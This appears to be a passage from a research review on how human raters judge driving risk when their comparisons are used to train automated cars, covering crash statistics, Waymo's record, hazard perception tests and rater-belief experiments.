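The evidence on speed is firmer, because authorities often change speed limits and researchers can compare crashes before and after. The standard formula, known as the power model, goes back to the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson. If the mean speed of traffic changes from V1 to V2, the number of crashes changes by a factor of

(V2/V1)^n

where n is larger for more severe crashes. In estimates from Elvik, Christensen and Amundsen (2004), in *Speed and Road Accidents*, a 10% lower mean speed goes with 32% fewer fatal crashes, and a 15% lower one with 44% fewer. Both imply an n of about 3.6.

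*Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, a later meta-analysis by Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, covered studies with data from after 2000 and found that the relationship remained strong. It also found the same relationship for individual drivers as for the mean speed of traffic. If carelessness in other ways explained much of fast drivers' higher crash rate, the relationship should be steeper among individuals than on roads where everyone slowed down together.

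The power model and the exponential model both fit the data very well. In the power model, slowing down by 10% has the same proportional effect at any speed. *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (2013) reports that in the exponential model, the effect depends on the size of the cut in km/h, so a 10% cut matters more on fast roads. If both models predict that slowing by 10% from 80 km/h prevents 32% of fatal crashes, the exponential model predicts that a 10% cut prevents 21% at 50 km/h and 44% at 120 km/h.

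These estimates allow a rough calculation of how misjudging speed affects perceived risk. A rater who thinks a car is 10% slower than it really is, but correctly understands how fatal crashes increase with speed, perceives about 68% of the risk. With a 20% error, the rater perceives about 45%. In the notation of the car-following example, b would be 0.68 or 0.45. However, the estimates describe average speeds over long distances, and driving 10 km/h faster adds more risk past a school at closing time than on an empty road.

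### The distance needed to observe deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They took the human fatality rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has exactly that rate, its chance of driving m miles without a death is

exp(−1.09·m/100,000,000)

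At the human fatality rate, the chance of having no deaths falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can be 95% confident that its fatality rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

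The table gives the average number of ten-second clips an engineer would have to collect to find one event of each kind. The figures are for a car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h), which covers a twelfth of a mile in ten seconds. The serious-injury rate is for human drivers in the cities where the taxi company Waymo operates.

| Event | Rate | Ten-second clips per event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 1.1 billion |
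| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 57 million |
| At-fault crash, SHRP2 drivers aged 35–54 | 3.9 per million miles | 3.1 million |
| At-fault near-crash, same drivers | 103.2 per million miles | 116,000 |

Each comparison, by contrast, gives the engineer an answer within seconds. This speed is largely why comparisons are attractive as training data, even though the raters have seen almost as few crashes as the engineer has.

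### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven far enough to give strong evidence about some of these outcomes. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their number of crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
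|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 |

That distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's table groups deaths with serious injuries. The comparison with human drivers is still convincing because their rate of serious-injury crashes is about 20 times the fatality rate above, so a large reduction can be detected after far fewer miles. If Waymo's true rate were equal to the human rate, the chance of seeing only 3 such crashes when 58 were expected would be negligible.

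IIHS made its own comparison with data from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The two comparisons are not fully independent, because both rely on crash reports that companies file with the US road-safety regulator and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

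The human average that Waymo compares its cars with includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. Waymo has considered using attentive, sober drivers instead, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The current comparison also leaves out motorways, and the cities involved have little snow.

Waymo's record is much less informative about individual manoeuvres. Its weakest result in the table is for crashes where one vehicle hits another from behind, the type most relevant to following distance. But the company counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 can include people driving into a stationary Waymo as well as Waymos hitting the car ahead. An engineer cannot tell from this total whether the cars' following distance is too short, too long or about right.

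An experiment could answer the question in principle. Suppose Waymo made half of its cars follow more closely, and this doubled the rate of such injury crashes. At the current rate of 88 in 271.3 million miles, each half of the fleet would have to drive about 70 million miles for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If closer following increased the rate by only 10%, each half would have to drive about 5 billion miles. Researchers can therefore use crash totals to validate a whole driving system, or to find a large mistake in it, long before they can use them to determine which of two similar clips is safer.

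### Why experience leaves risky habits in place

An individual driver has far less evidence than Waymo. At the SHRP2 rate, a middle-aged driver who covers 12,000 miles a year causes a crash about once every 21 years. Rear-end crashes are rarer. The five that Megariotis found among experienced adults work out to about one every 47 years, though a rate based on so few crashes is very rough.

If a habit of following closely made rear-end crashes four times as likely, as in the car-following example, about 65% of drivers with the habit would still have had no rear-end crashes after five years, compared with 90% of other drivers.

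Near-crashes could correct the habit sooner, since by Seacrist and colleagues' count the same middle-aged driver would cause a rear-end near-crash almost once a year. But nobody gets hurt in a near-crash, and drivers who brake in time may blame the car ahead or credit their own quick reactions. In the 100-Car study, drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes, so the near-crashes had evidently not made them safer than the other drivers. Because the study counted both over the same period, it cannot show whether a driver left more room after a particular near-crash.

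Choosing only raters who have never crashed would leave in most of the close followers, since about two thirds of them in the example have a clean record after five years. It would also remove some drivers who had learned from a crash that their usual gap was too short.

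## Studies of expert and trained judges of traffic risk

An engineer might prefer to ask professionals about risk, such as driving instructors or police drivers, because most drivers learn so little from their own crashes. Professionals tend to notice hazards sooner than other drivers, but a person can notice a hazard quickly without knowing how likely it is to end in a crash. Most research on expert drivers has measured only how well they notice hazards.

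### How hazard perception tests work

In a hazard perception test, a person watches film shot from the driver's seat and presses a button on seeing a hazard develop, such as a van starting to pull out of a side road. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026), a report for the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, describes how the British licensing test is scored. Each hazard has a scoring window that opens when the hazard first appears and closes when it is too late to avoid a collision. Viewers earn 5 points for pressing early in the window, fewer for pressing later and none for missing it.

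Two viewers may see the van at the same moment but press the button at different times, because one waits until a collision seems likely. The timing of the press therefore reflects risk tolerance and self-confidence as well as perception.

A newer version, the hazard prediction test, avoids much of this problem. The film cuts to black just as the hazard begins to develop, and viewers predict what happens next, so they don't have to decide whether the event is dangerous enough to report. When researchers left the last frame visible instead, the test did not separate experienced drivers from novices. Raftery and Wundersitz suggest that a frozen picture gives everyone time to search for clues. If so, letting lay raters pause and replay the clips could help them catch up with experts.

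### Novices, experienced drivers and professionals

In 1991 the psychologists Frank McKenna and Jeff Crick compared novices, experienced drivers, and police drivers with similar experience but more training. According to the University of Reading's *Improving road safety by developing a hazard perception test for drivers*, the police reacted fastest and the novices slowest. Training probably explains part of the police drivers' lead, but people who become police drivers may also have been better drivers to begin with.

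Most later studies also found that experienced drivers did better than novices, although some found no difference. Some studies counted people with nearly eight years of driving as novices, while others counted people with one year as experienced. Test designers tend to keep the clips on which experienced drivers do better and drop the others, so a gap on the finished test doesn't show that experienced drivers would do better on a random sample of traffic.

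Crundall and Kroll, in *Prediction and perception of hazards in professional drivers*, showed film from fire engines on emergency training runs around Nottingham to 20 ordinary drivers, 21 firefighters who had not finished their emergency driving course, and 43 experienced fire-engine drivers. The firefighters took 1.58 seconds on average to press a button in response to a hazard, and the ordinary drivers took 1.74 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 m in that 0.16-second difference.

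The experienced fire-engine drivers pressed the button no sooner than the firefighters in training, but eye tracking showed that they looked at the hazards sooner, after 0.83 seconds instead of 0.96. They looked at 91% of the hazards but pressed for only 80%, while the firefighters in training looked at 85% and pressed for 85%. Crundall and Kroll suggest that the experienced drivers saw some hazards but didn't press because they thought they could handle them. The difference in how often the groups pressed could be due to chance, but earlier research on police drivers found a similar pattern. *Creating a hazard-based training and assessment tool for emergency response drivers*, by Kroll, Mackenzie and colleagues, reports that police identified no more hazards than other drivers but looked longer at possible sources of danger and showed more skin responses, a sign of arousal.

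An expert's own driving skill is the wrong standard for judging risk to a planner that does not share that skill. Crundall and Kroll propose defining a hazard as something that would make an *average* driver brake suddenly. An engineer could similarly ask expert raters whether the automated car could cope with a situation, and give them the car's reaction time and braking distance.

Professional drivers also do not always have good judgement. Crundall and Kroll split the experienced fire-engine drivers into a low-risk group, who reported an average of 0.56 past collisions, and a high-risk group, who reported an average of 2.85. The button test did not distinguish the groups, but the low-risk drivers were better at predicting what would happen next. The groups were small and the collisions were self-reported. Still, a prediction test seems a better way to choose expert raters than job title.

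Experts may not need to know the roads in the clips. Kroll and colleagues found that drivers from four English counties did as well on film from another county as on film from their own. Nationality mattered more than county. In a study that Crundall and Kroll describe, Chinese drivers, perhaps because they were used to more hazardous traffic, responded to fewer hazards than British drivers. The prediction test reduced the differences between countries, so the drivers may have foreseen much the same events but disagreed about which were worth reporting.

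Lay people also have some skill at this task. In *Hazard Perception and Prediction test for walking, riding a bike and driving*, Castro, Muela and colleagues (2020) showed 79 people in Spain clips filmed from a car. Experienced drivers averaged 8.4 out of 10, and people without a driving licence averaged 6.7. Fourteen cyclists who had a licence but drove little averaged 8.2, so even limited driving experience may be enough to do well on clear hazards.

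### Better by what standard?

In these tests, an answer counts as correct if it matches a hazard that the researchers chose in advance. For example, Crundall and Kroll chose theirs with fire-service staff. If a van pulls out a second later, the film confirms the choice, but a rating of how dangerous a scene is has no such check. *Gender and hazard perception skills in relation to road traffic police officers* used trained officers' ratings of traffic photographs as an expert standard. Unless those ratings are accurate, agreeing with them doesn't show that someone else's rating is accurate.

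Findings conflict on whether experience makes people rate traffic as more dangerous. Kroll and colleagues cite several studies in which inexperienced drivers gave lower risk ratings than experienced ones, and others that found no difference. Castro and colleagues cite work in which novices gave higher ratings. Without the objective risk of each scene, we can't tell from these results which group is better calibrated.

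Choosing hazards by panel also hides disagreement among experts. If a panel keeps only the clips that its members agree contain a hazard, the test doesn't measure how often experts would agree on ordinary traffic. An engineer could measure this by having two experts separately judge the same random sample of clips.

### Do scores predict crashes?

Later crashes are a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion. The table includes the main results that Raftery and Wundersitz review. The interval for Queensland comes from Horswill, Hill and Wetton's *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash*.

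| Drivers | Comparison | Crashes in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales | Failed the test at least twice, compared with passed first time | 1.83 times the risk (95% interval 1.27–2.63) |
| New drivers in Queensland | Failed, compared with passed | 25% more likely (6–48%) |
| New drivers in Britain | Highest scores, compared with lowest passing scores | 4.5% fewer |
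| Young drivers in California | Higher scores, compared with lower scores | No correlation |

The Australian results suggest that the tests measure something relevant to safety. The New South Wales study is the strongest, because it used official records of both test results and crashes. But it linked failing the test to crashing only among men, whose crash risk was 2.5 times as high if they had failed at least twice. Raftery and Wundersitz note that repeated failure may also reflect poor language comprehension or a willingness to take risks. The Queensland figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the pass mark that best separated drivers who crashed from those who did not.

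Even if the 25% difference in crash rates is real, the test is a poor predictor of whether one person will crash. If 8% of the drivers who pass crash within a year, only 10% of those who fail will. Crashes also depend on how fast people drive and whether they drive tired or drunk, none of which affects their choice between two clips at a desk. A good score is therefore some evidence that a rater will notice hazards, but weak evidence that their comparisons will favour safer driving.

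The British government made the test compulsory for new drivers in 2002, and crashes that did not involve low-speed manoeuvres then fell by an estimated 11.3%. Kroll and colleagues point out that the 95% confidence interval extends down to 0.3%. Raftery and Wundersitz report a 3% reduction in crashes for which the driver accepted some blame. Either reduction could come from learners practising for the test or from the worst drivers getting their licences later, so neither measures how well a score predicts crashes.

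### Experience without feedback

Hazard perception improves only slowly with driving experience. Horswill, Garth and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of performance feedback on drivers' hazard perception ability and self-ratings*, suggest that poor feedback may be part of the reason. A driver who fails to notice a child between parked cars usually passes without incident and never learns of the mistake. Professionals have the same problem unless someone reviews their driving with them, and instructors rarely hear whether a former pupil has crashed.

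Years of practice alone probably don't qualify someone as an expert rater. *Motorcycling experience and hazard perception* (2013) found that motorcyclists with advanced training had better hazard perception, but the results raised concerns about the effects of experience alone. Horswill, Anstey and colleagues studied 271 drivers aged 65 and over, most of whom had presumably driven for decades, and found that those who were slow to respond to hazards were more likely to report past crashes.

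Experience can improve one judgement while making another worse. Experienced drivers are better at spotting hazards, but Ramkhalawansingh and Trick cite a 1991 finding that drivers follow more closely as they gain experience. An engineer who chose raters for their hazard perception could therefore end up with a panel that favours short following distances.

### Skid training and confidence

Nordic countries tried to make young drivers safer by teaching them to control a car on slippery roads, with disappointing results. In *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, Glad (1988) found that Norway's slippery-road course increased men's crash risk for a couple of years, while a course on driving in the dark reduced it. Neither course affected women's risk.

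Christensen and Glad (1996) then used three methods to study a similar course for drivers of heavy vehicles. All three indicated a higher crash risk among drivers who had taken the course, but only one increase was statistically significant. A later Norwegian course, which took account of young drivers' different attitudes, seems to have avoided the harm without bringing a clear benefit. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) found no significant effect on crashes or confidence among 169 driving-school students, although a sample that small could easily miss a change in crash risk.

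*How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, blames overconfidence. The courses are too short for drivers to master the complex and sometimes counterintuitive movements that stop a skid, but they leave believing they have mastered them. Evidence from Finland fits this explanation. After Finland added skid training to its driving curriculum in 1990, new drivers were more confident and less afraid of slippery roads, but had no fewer crashes on them.

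*Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill* tested whether the type of training affects confidence by randomly assigning 53 Swedish learners to two groups. One group practised braking and swerving to become as skilled as possible, while the other learned that their skill in an emergency was limited and unpredictable. The first group later rated their skill more highly, although the two groups performed about equally well.

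Crashes can increase even when drivers' judgement of risk improves. Norwegian drivers may have overestimated the risk of slippery roads before the course, and the course may then have reduced their perceived risk by more than it reduced the real risk. In the car-following example, correcting raters who perceive twice the real risk doubles the crash rate, because they no longer leave more room than they think worthwhile. An engineer who corrects raters' overestimates of risk should therefore expect the car to take more risk, and has to decide whether that is acceptable.

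Training in hazard perception has a better record. Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education*, combined studies of many methods and found moderate to large improvements. Some of the improvement may come from practice at the test, because the training often resembles the test. However, Raftery and Wundersitz describe a randomised trial in which six weeks of online training, based on videos of real crashes, reduced heavy braking and speeding in people's own cars. The improvement was still present about eight weeks after the course. Evidence that such training prevents crashes is weaker. A shorter American course reduced crashes among young men but not among young women, and had no significant effect overall.

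### Teaching drivers to keep a headway

Drivers can quickly learn to judge gaps if someone tells them how far off they are. In the 2007 experiment in *Learning headway estimation in driving*, drivers tried to hold gaps of 1 or 2 seconds in real traffic at 50, 80 and 100 km/h. One training method expressed gaps in seconds, and the other in metres and car lengths. The researchers tracked 18 drivers' progress with each method.

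The drivers were poor at the task before training. They improved significantly after one trial with feedback, at about the same rate at every speed and with both methods. They retained what they had learned for at least a month, the longest period the study examined. They seem to have learned from the view of the road and the experimenter's corrections, and the choice of units made little difference.

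This training taught drivers to recognise a gap of a given length, but the experimenters chose the length. A rater with the same training could identify a 1-second gap accurately and still believe it is safe.

The two-second rule gives drivers a target but no feedback. In Ramkhalawansingh and Trick's simulator, telling drivers to use the rule produced headways no longer than telling them to keep the minimum safe distance, perhaps because drivers counted too fast.

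In a second experiment, the researchers gave 20 fully licensed drivers a live display of their headway. A needle turned from green to red when the headway fell below 2 seconds, and drivers earned a token for every ten seconds above it. Their headway averaged 2.58 seconds. The tokens did not lengthen headways significantly, so most of the effect probably came from the live measurement and the colour change. The comparison with the two-second rule is imperfect because different people took part in the two experiments, and the second group had a smaller share of men. The colour also indicated which gaps to regard as safe. Raters who saw a similar gauge beside a clip might simply follow its threshold, which an engineer could apply without asking them.

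### Training raters to fit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people turn their goals into comparisons, without changing the goals. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a system on people's judgments.) They compared two main rules for judging a clip. Under partial return, the rater adds up the rewards and penalties in the clip. Under regret, the rater judges how much worse the choices in the clip were than the best ones available.

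The two rules can rank the same two driving clips in opposite order. In the car-following example, for crash-free clips with gaps of 1.31 and 2.0 seconds, partial return favours the shorter gap by 0.69, while regret favours the longer one by 0.81 because it counts the risk the car took.

Participants played a game in which a delivery vehicle moved around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining points for coins and for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of routes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions: showing people each route's score under one of the rules, training them to calculate that score, and changing the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage the first rule, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage the second.

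| Intervention | Rule | People with intervention / control | Answers moved towards the rule? | Learned reward improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the scores | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the scores | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
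| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Changed question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changed question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the scores worked, but an engineer who could calculate them would already know the reward and would not need raters. Training is more practical, but training in regret did not carry over to a new spaceship game with different rewards. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers were already fairly close to the regret rule.

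Changing the question had unpredictable effects. In a version of the game where tunnels led to random places, asking about decision-making did not significantly move answers towards regret. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" did, although the researchers wrote that question to encourage a different rule.

Most of the groups had only nine or ten people. The significance tests compared individual answers, and each person gave many, so the results are probably less certain than they look. The evidence that the learned reward improved also comes from comparing graphs by eye rather than from a statistical test.

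For driving, regret is the more useful rule because it makes raters consider crashes that could have happened. But in the game, participants learned the true rewards and how the vehicle moved before they compared anything. On a real road, raters would have to estimate the crash risk themselves, so they would need to be taught about risk as well as trained to follow the regret rule.

### What to ask expert raters for

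Expert raters are most likely to be useful for clips in which a hazard is developing, such as a cyclist about to move around a parked van. An engineer can ask them to mark the hazard and predict what will happen next, then check their predictions against the rest of the recording. This measures each expert's accuracy on the engineer's own clips, so those who predict best can be given more weight. The marks can also draw lay raters' attention to hazards they would have missed.

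There is much less reason to trust experts' intuition about a clip of one car steadily following another with a gap of 1.3 seconds. Nothing is about to happen, so their skill at foreseeing events gives them little advantage, and their own driving may have taught them that the gap is safe. They could still apply a written limit consistently, but the limit should come from measured reaction times, braking distances and crash data. Companies that already use trained raters, such as Waymo, could test experts' intuition by asking them to estimate how much more often a car would crash with one gap than with another, and comparing their answers with simulations.

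Experts also have no special authority over how much delay the public should accept for a given reduction in risk. If a police driver and a commuter agree on the chance of a crash but disagree about whether to overtake, the police driver's training does not settle the disagreement.

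## Experiments in which people judge automated driving

People who ride in an automated car usually want it to drive more cautiously than they drive themselves. If lay raters' comparisons reflect this preference, they may teach a car to leave more room than the raters leave in everyday traffic. But part of the preference seems to come from doubts about the car, and those doubts may be wrong or may fade.

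### Riding with one's own driving style

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) first suggested this, in an experiment with only 15 students. The students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. At a later session, they rode through parts of the same route as passengers in an automated car. In each of four traffic situations, they experienced four driving styles in random order: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own.

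The students did not know that one of the styles was their own. The researchers changed the scenery and the look of the other cars, and smoothed the recorded steering, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving from the simulator's quirks.

After each situation, the students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it seemed to their own. Basu and colleagues used measurements such as headway, the room left when changing lanes and the speed in turns to score how defensive each style was. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = .012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one situation.

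Most of the students thought they were choosing their own style. In each situation, 80 to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of .86 with that of the style they believed was closest to their own. The style they believed was closest had a correlation of only .40 with their actual style, and in each situation 46 to 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving.

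The p-value makes the preference for defensive driving look more certain than it is, because the test used about 61 choices from only 15 students. If each student's choices had been perfectly correlated across situations, the same average difference would give a p-value of about .22. The correct p-value lies between the two. The correlation of .86 is more certain, since its 95% confidence interval would run from about .62 to .95 even with only 15 independent observations. For the correlation of .40, the interval would run from −.14 to .76, so the students may have known their own style moderately well or not at all.

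The preference also depended on the situation. It was significant for a lane change with a fast car approaching in the other lane, and for a left turn at a traffic light. When a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, the students tended to choose more aggressive driving than their own, partly because the "defensive" car left less room than several of them had. One student, who didn't know they were judging their own driving, felt that the car had left more room than they would have.

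The students answered both questions about the same rides, so the correlation of .86 has two possible explanations. They may want a car to drive as they think they drive, or they may like a style for other reasons and then assume it is theirs, since most drivers think well of their own driving. In either case, a driver's real habits are a poor guide to which clips they will prefer. Someone who usually keeps a 1-second gap but thinks of themselves as careful may well choose the clip with the longer gap.

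### A survey and a study of lane position

In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. They scored each answer as 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive. For example, driving more than 5 mph over the speed limit on a highway scored 1. The average was 0.482 for people's own driving and 0.381 for the car they wanted. Each score covers six questions, so the gap is a little more than the effect of changing one answer from moderate to cautious.

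People who distrusted self-driving cars wanted one that was clearly less aggressive than themselves, while people who trusted them showed no significant difference between their own driving and the driving they wanted from the car. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that people who trust the technology want it to drive as they do. That conclusion is too strong. The same people gave both sets of answers, but Craig and Nojoumian used a test meant for two separate groups. A test that compared each person's two answers would have been better at detecting a small difference. The participants were also unpaid volunteers recruited online and at a university, and they described their driving from memory.

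Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, studied steering in a moving simulator with a full car cabin. They recruited 42 people in Germany, but 10 dropped out with motion sickness. The remaining 32 first steered along a winding 5 km country road, supposedly to get to know it, while the researchers secretly recorded them. They were then driven along the same road in four automated styles, in dry weather and in rain. A passive style took bends gently and shifted away from oncoming trucks by up to 22 cm. Another style kept to the centre of the lane, a sporty one cut corners, and the fourth replayed the participant's own steering.

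| Style | Trust (out of 5) | Comfort (out of 10) | Relaxation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 3.95 | 8.40 | 8.62 |
| Centre of the lane | 3.89 | 7.92 | 7.79 |
| Own steering, replayed | 3.55 | 7.06 | 7.05 |
| Sporty | 3.04 | 5.80 | 5.60 |

The passive style scored better than the participants' own steering on all three measures, and only 18% of participants clearly recognised the replay. These results are consistent with those of Basu and colleagues, but Haselberger and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people like their own style.

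Participants may also have disliked the replay for reasons that had little to do with caution. Half of them had never used a driving simulator, so their steering was probably less steady than usual. Participants rated the car that kept to the centre of the lane as more reliable than their own replay, although that car made no room for trucks. The ratings also do not show which style was safest. Moving away from a truck lowers the risk of a head-on crash but brings the wheels closer to the edge of the road.

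Only 15% of participants clearly noticed differences in how the cars reacted to oncoming traffic, yet oncoming trucks made participants significantly less relaxed with every driving style except the passive one. Raters who are asked to name the feature behind each choice, as in one of the early simulator studies, may therefore leave out behaviour that affected them.

### Beliefs about the car's ability

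If people who distrust a car want it to drive more gently, their comparisons must depend partly on what they think it can do. Dandekar and colleagues built this into the standard choice formula by changing what a clip's score measures. In their version, the rater estimates how well things would turn out after each decision in the clip if the car kept driving as the rater believes it drives. The rater then subtracts how well things would turn out, on average, with the car's usual choice in that situation. The clip's score is the sum of these differences, with later decisions counting slightly less.

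Suppose one clip shows a car overtaking a tractor and another shows it waiting behind. Overtaking gains 10 points for the time saved, and a crash loses 1,000. A rater who thinks the car would mishandle one overtaking manoeuvre in 1,000 and crash expects to lose 1 point on average, so prefers overtaking. A rater who thinks this would happen one time in 50 expects to lose 20 points, so prefers waiting. The two may disagree only about how well the car drives, and judge the road, the tractor and the oncoming traffic the same way.

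In the car-following example, b therefore combines a belief about traffic with a belief about the car. A value of b measured with clips of human drivers might not apply when raters think a computer is driving.

Many raters will probably start with a low opinion of the car. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two-thirds of people would not feel safe in self-driving cars* reports an international poll in which answers varied widely by country. In Denmark, 46% of people said they would feel safe in a car without a human driver, while in the Philippines 88% said they would not.

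### What raters should believe

Raters should ideally judge each manoeuvre by how well the car will be able to drive after training. They could assume perfect driving if comparisons were unlimited and error-free and the car could carry out any plan perfectly. But real cars have imperfect sensors and limited training data, so raters who assume perfect driving may recommend manoeuvres that the car cannot perform safely.

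The bound described earlier, d/(1 − γ), limits the loss from one misjudged action under idealised conditions. Dandekar and colleagues also prove a tighter version that weights each error by how often the trained car encounters that situation. An error about a situation that makes up a thousandth of the car's driving adds at most a thousandth as much to the bound as an equal error about a situation that makes up all of it. Mistaken beliefs about ordinary following could therefore cause more loss than equally large mistakes about rare emergencies. But mistakes about emergencies may be much larger, because an emergency can end in a crash.

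The researchers tested the idea in a simulation on a grid of 49 squares. An agent earned 200 points for reaching a goal and lost 200 for falling off a cliff. At each step it had a fixed chance of moving at random, which represented a real car's shortcomings. Simulated raters compared the agent's routes using an assumed value for this chance, which could be wrong. The researchers then trained the agent on these comparisons. The table shows the agent's average score.

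| Chance of a random move, as raters believed | Real chance 0 | Real chance 0.1 | Real chance 0.3 | Real chance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the real chance was 0.1, raters who assumed a perfect agent did better than raters who knew the real chance. Scores also did not fall steadily as beliefs became less accurate, so the match between belief and ability explains only part of the pattern.

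Raters did more harm by underrating a good agent than by overrating a clumsy one. When they believed that a perfect agent moved at random 30% of the time, it lost 6.2 points, but when they believed that the clumsiest agent was perfect, it lost only 1.1. The balance would probably be different on a real road, because the penalty for the cliff was only as large as the reward for the goal, whereas a fatal crash is far worse than a late arrival.

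### Too cautious for some cars and too bold for others

Most raters know only how people drive, but an automated car can be better than a person in some respects and worse in others. It may react faster, for example. By Hutchinson's braking test, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a headway of more than 1.5 seconds, while a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds needs only a little more than 0.5 seconds. A rater who pictures a human driver will favour a longer gap than the car needs to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead.

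Now suppose that the same car fails to recognise a braking vehicle in 1 out of 100 cases, and in those cases takes 2.5 seconds to react. At a 1-second gap, it will crash in 1% of hard-braking events. But a rater who watches 20 clips of the car responding to a braking vehicle has an 82% chance of seeing only prompt reactions, and may then conclude that the gap is perfectly safe.

A longer gap that would help a human driver may not prevent these crashes. At 100 km/h, with both cars braking at 7 m/s², lengthening the headway from 1.31 to 2.0 seconds would reduce the impact speed in the failed cases from 63 to 50 km/h, but the car would crash just as often. To avoid them, it needs either better sensors or a headway above 2.5 seconds. Raters can't work this out from their own driving, because human reaction times vary much more smoothly than the car's. They would need to know how often the car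 fails and how long each failure lasts.

### The effect of one video

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether changing people's beliefs about a car changes their comparisons. They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey the rules and overtake a slower car successfully. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw no video.

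Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed the car driving legally on the same route for the same length of time, but it drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

To screen for attention, the researchers kept only participants who strongly preferred normal driving to both hitting a guardrail and running a red light, and who were extremely confident in those preferences. This left 146 people. The researchers then randomly removed eight to make the groups equal in size, leaving 138, and averaged the answers that each person had given with extremely high confidence.

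People who had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than people who had seen the good driving (p = .015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would have the more cautious average answer about 66% of the time, assuming no ties.

Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show whether the crashes made people more cautious, the good driving made them bolder, or both. The crash video may also have reminded people that driving is dangerous, rather than changing their opinion of this car. The researchers tried to check this by asking people which skills the car should learn. A language model scored the replies of people who had seen the crashes as more worried about the car's safety. That supports the researchers' explanation, but people who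 had become more nervous about traffic in general might have replied similarly.

Filtering is another weakness. The researchers dropped 44% of the participants before the final balancing, then kept only the answers that participants were extremely confident in. If the videos affected confidence as well as preference, the groups' remaining answers are not strictly comparable. Nobody trained a car on the answers either, so the size of the effect on driving is unknown.

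Still, a single video shifted people's answers, even though every clip they compared showed legal driving without a crash. A car trained on comparisons from people who have just read about an accident may therefore drive differently from one trained on comparisons from people who ride in driverless taxis every week.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the car's known limitations, showing them typical recordings of its current driving, and updating these recordings as training proceeds. They warn that hiding failures would be manipulation. But if a car rarely crashes, a random sample of its driving will probably contain no crash, so raters would in effect see only good driving. They would learn more from a stated failure rate that has been checked against crash records.

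### Which movements feel dangerous

The largest set of ratings comes from researchers in Delft and Dresden. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who imagined using an automated car on a motorway. In the 105 scripted events, the car ahead braked hard, another car merged in front, or the automated car itself merged. People watched each event as a series of six-second clips and rated the most dangerous moment in each clip from 0 to 10.

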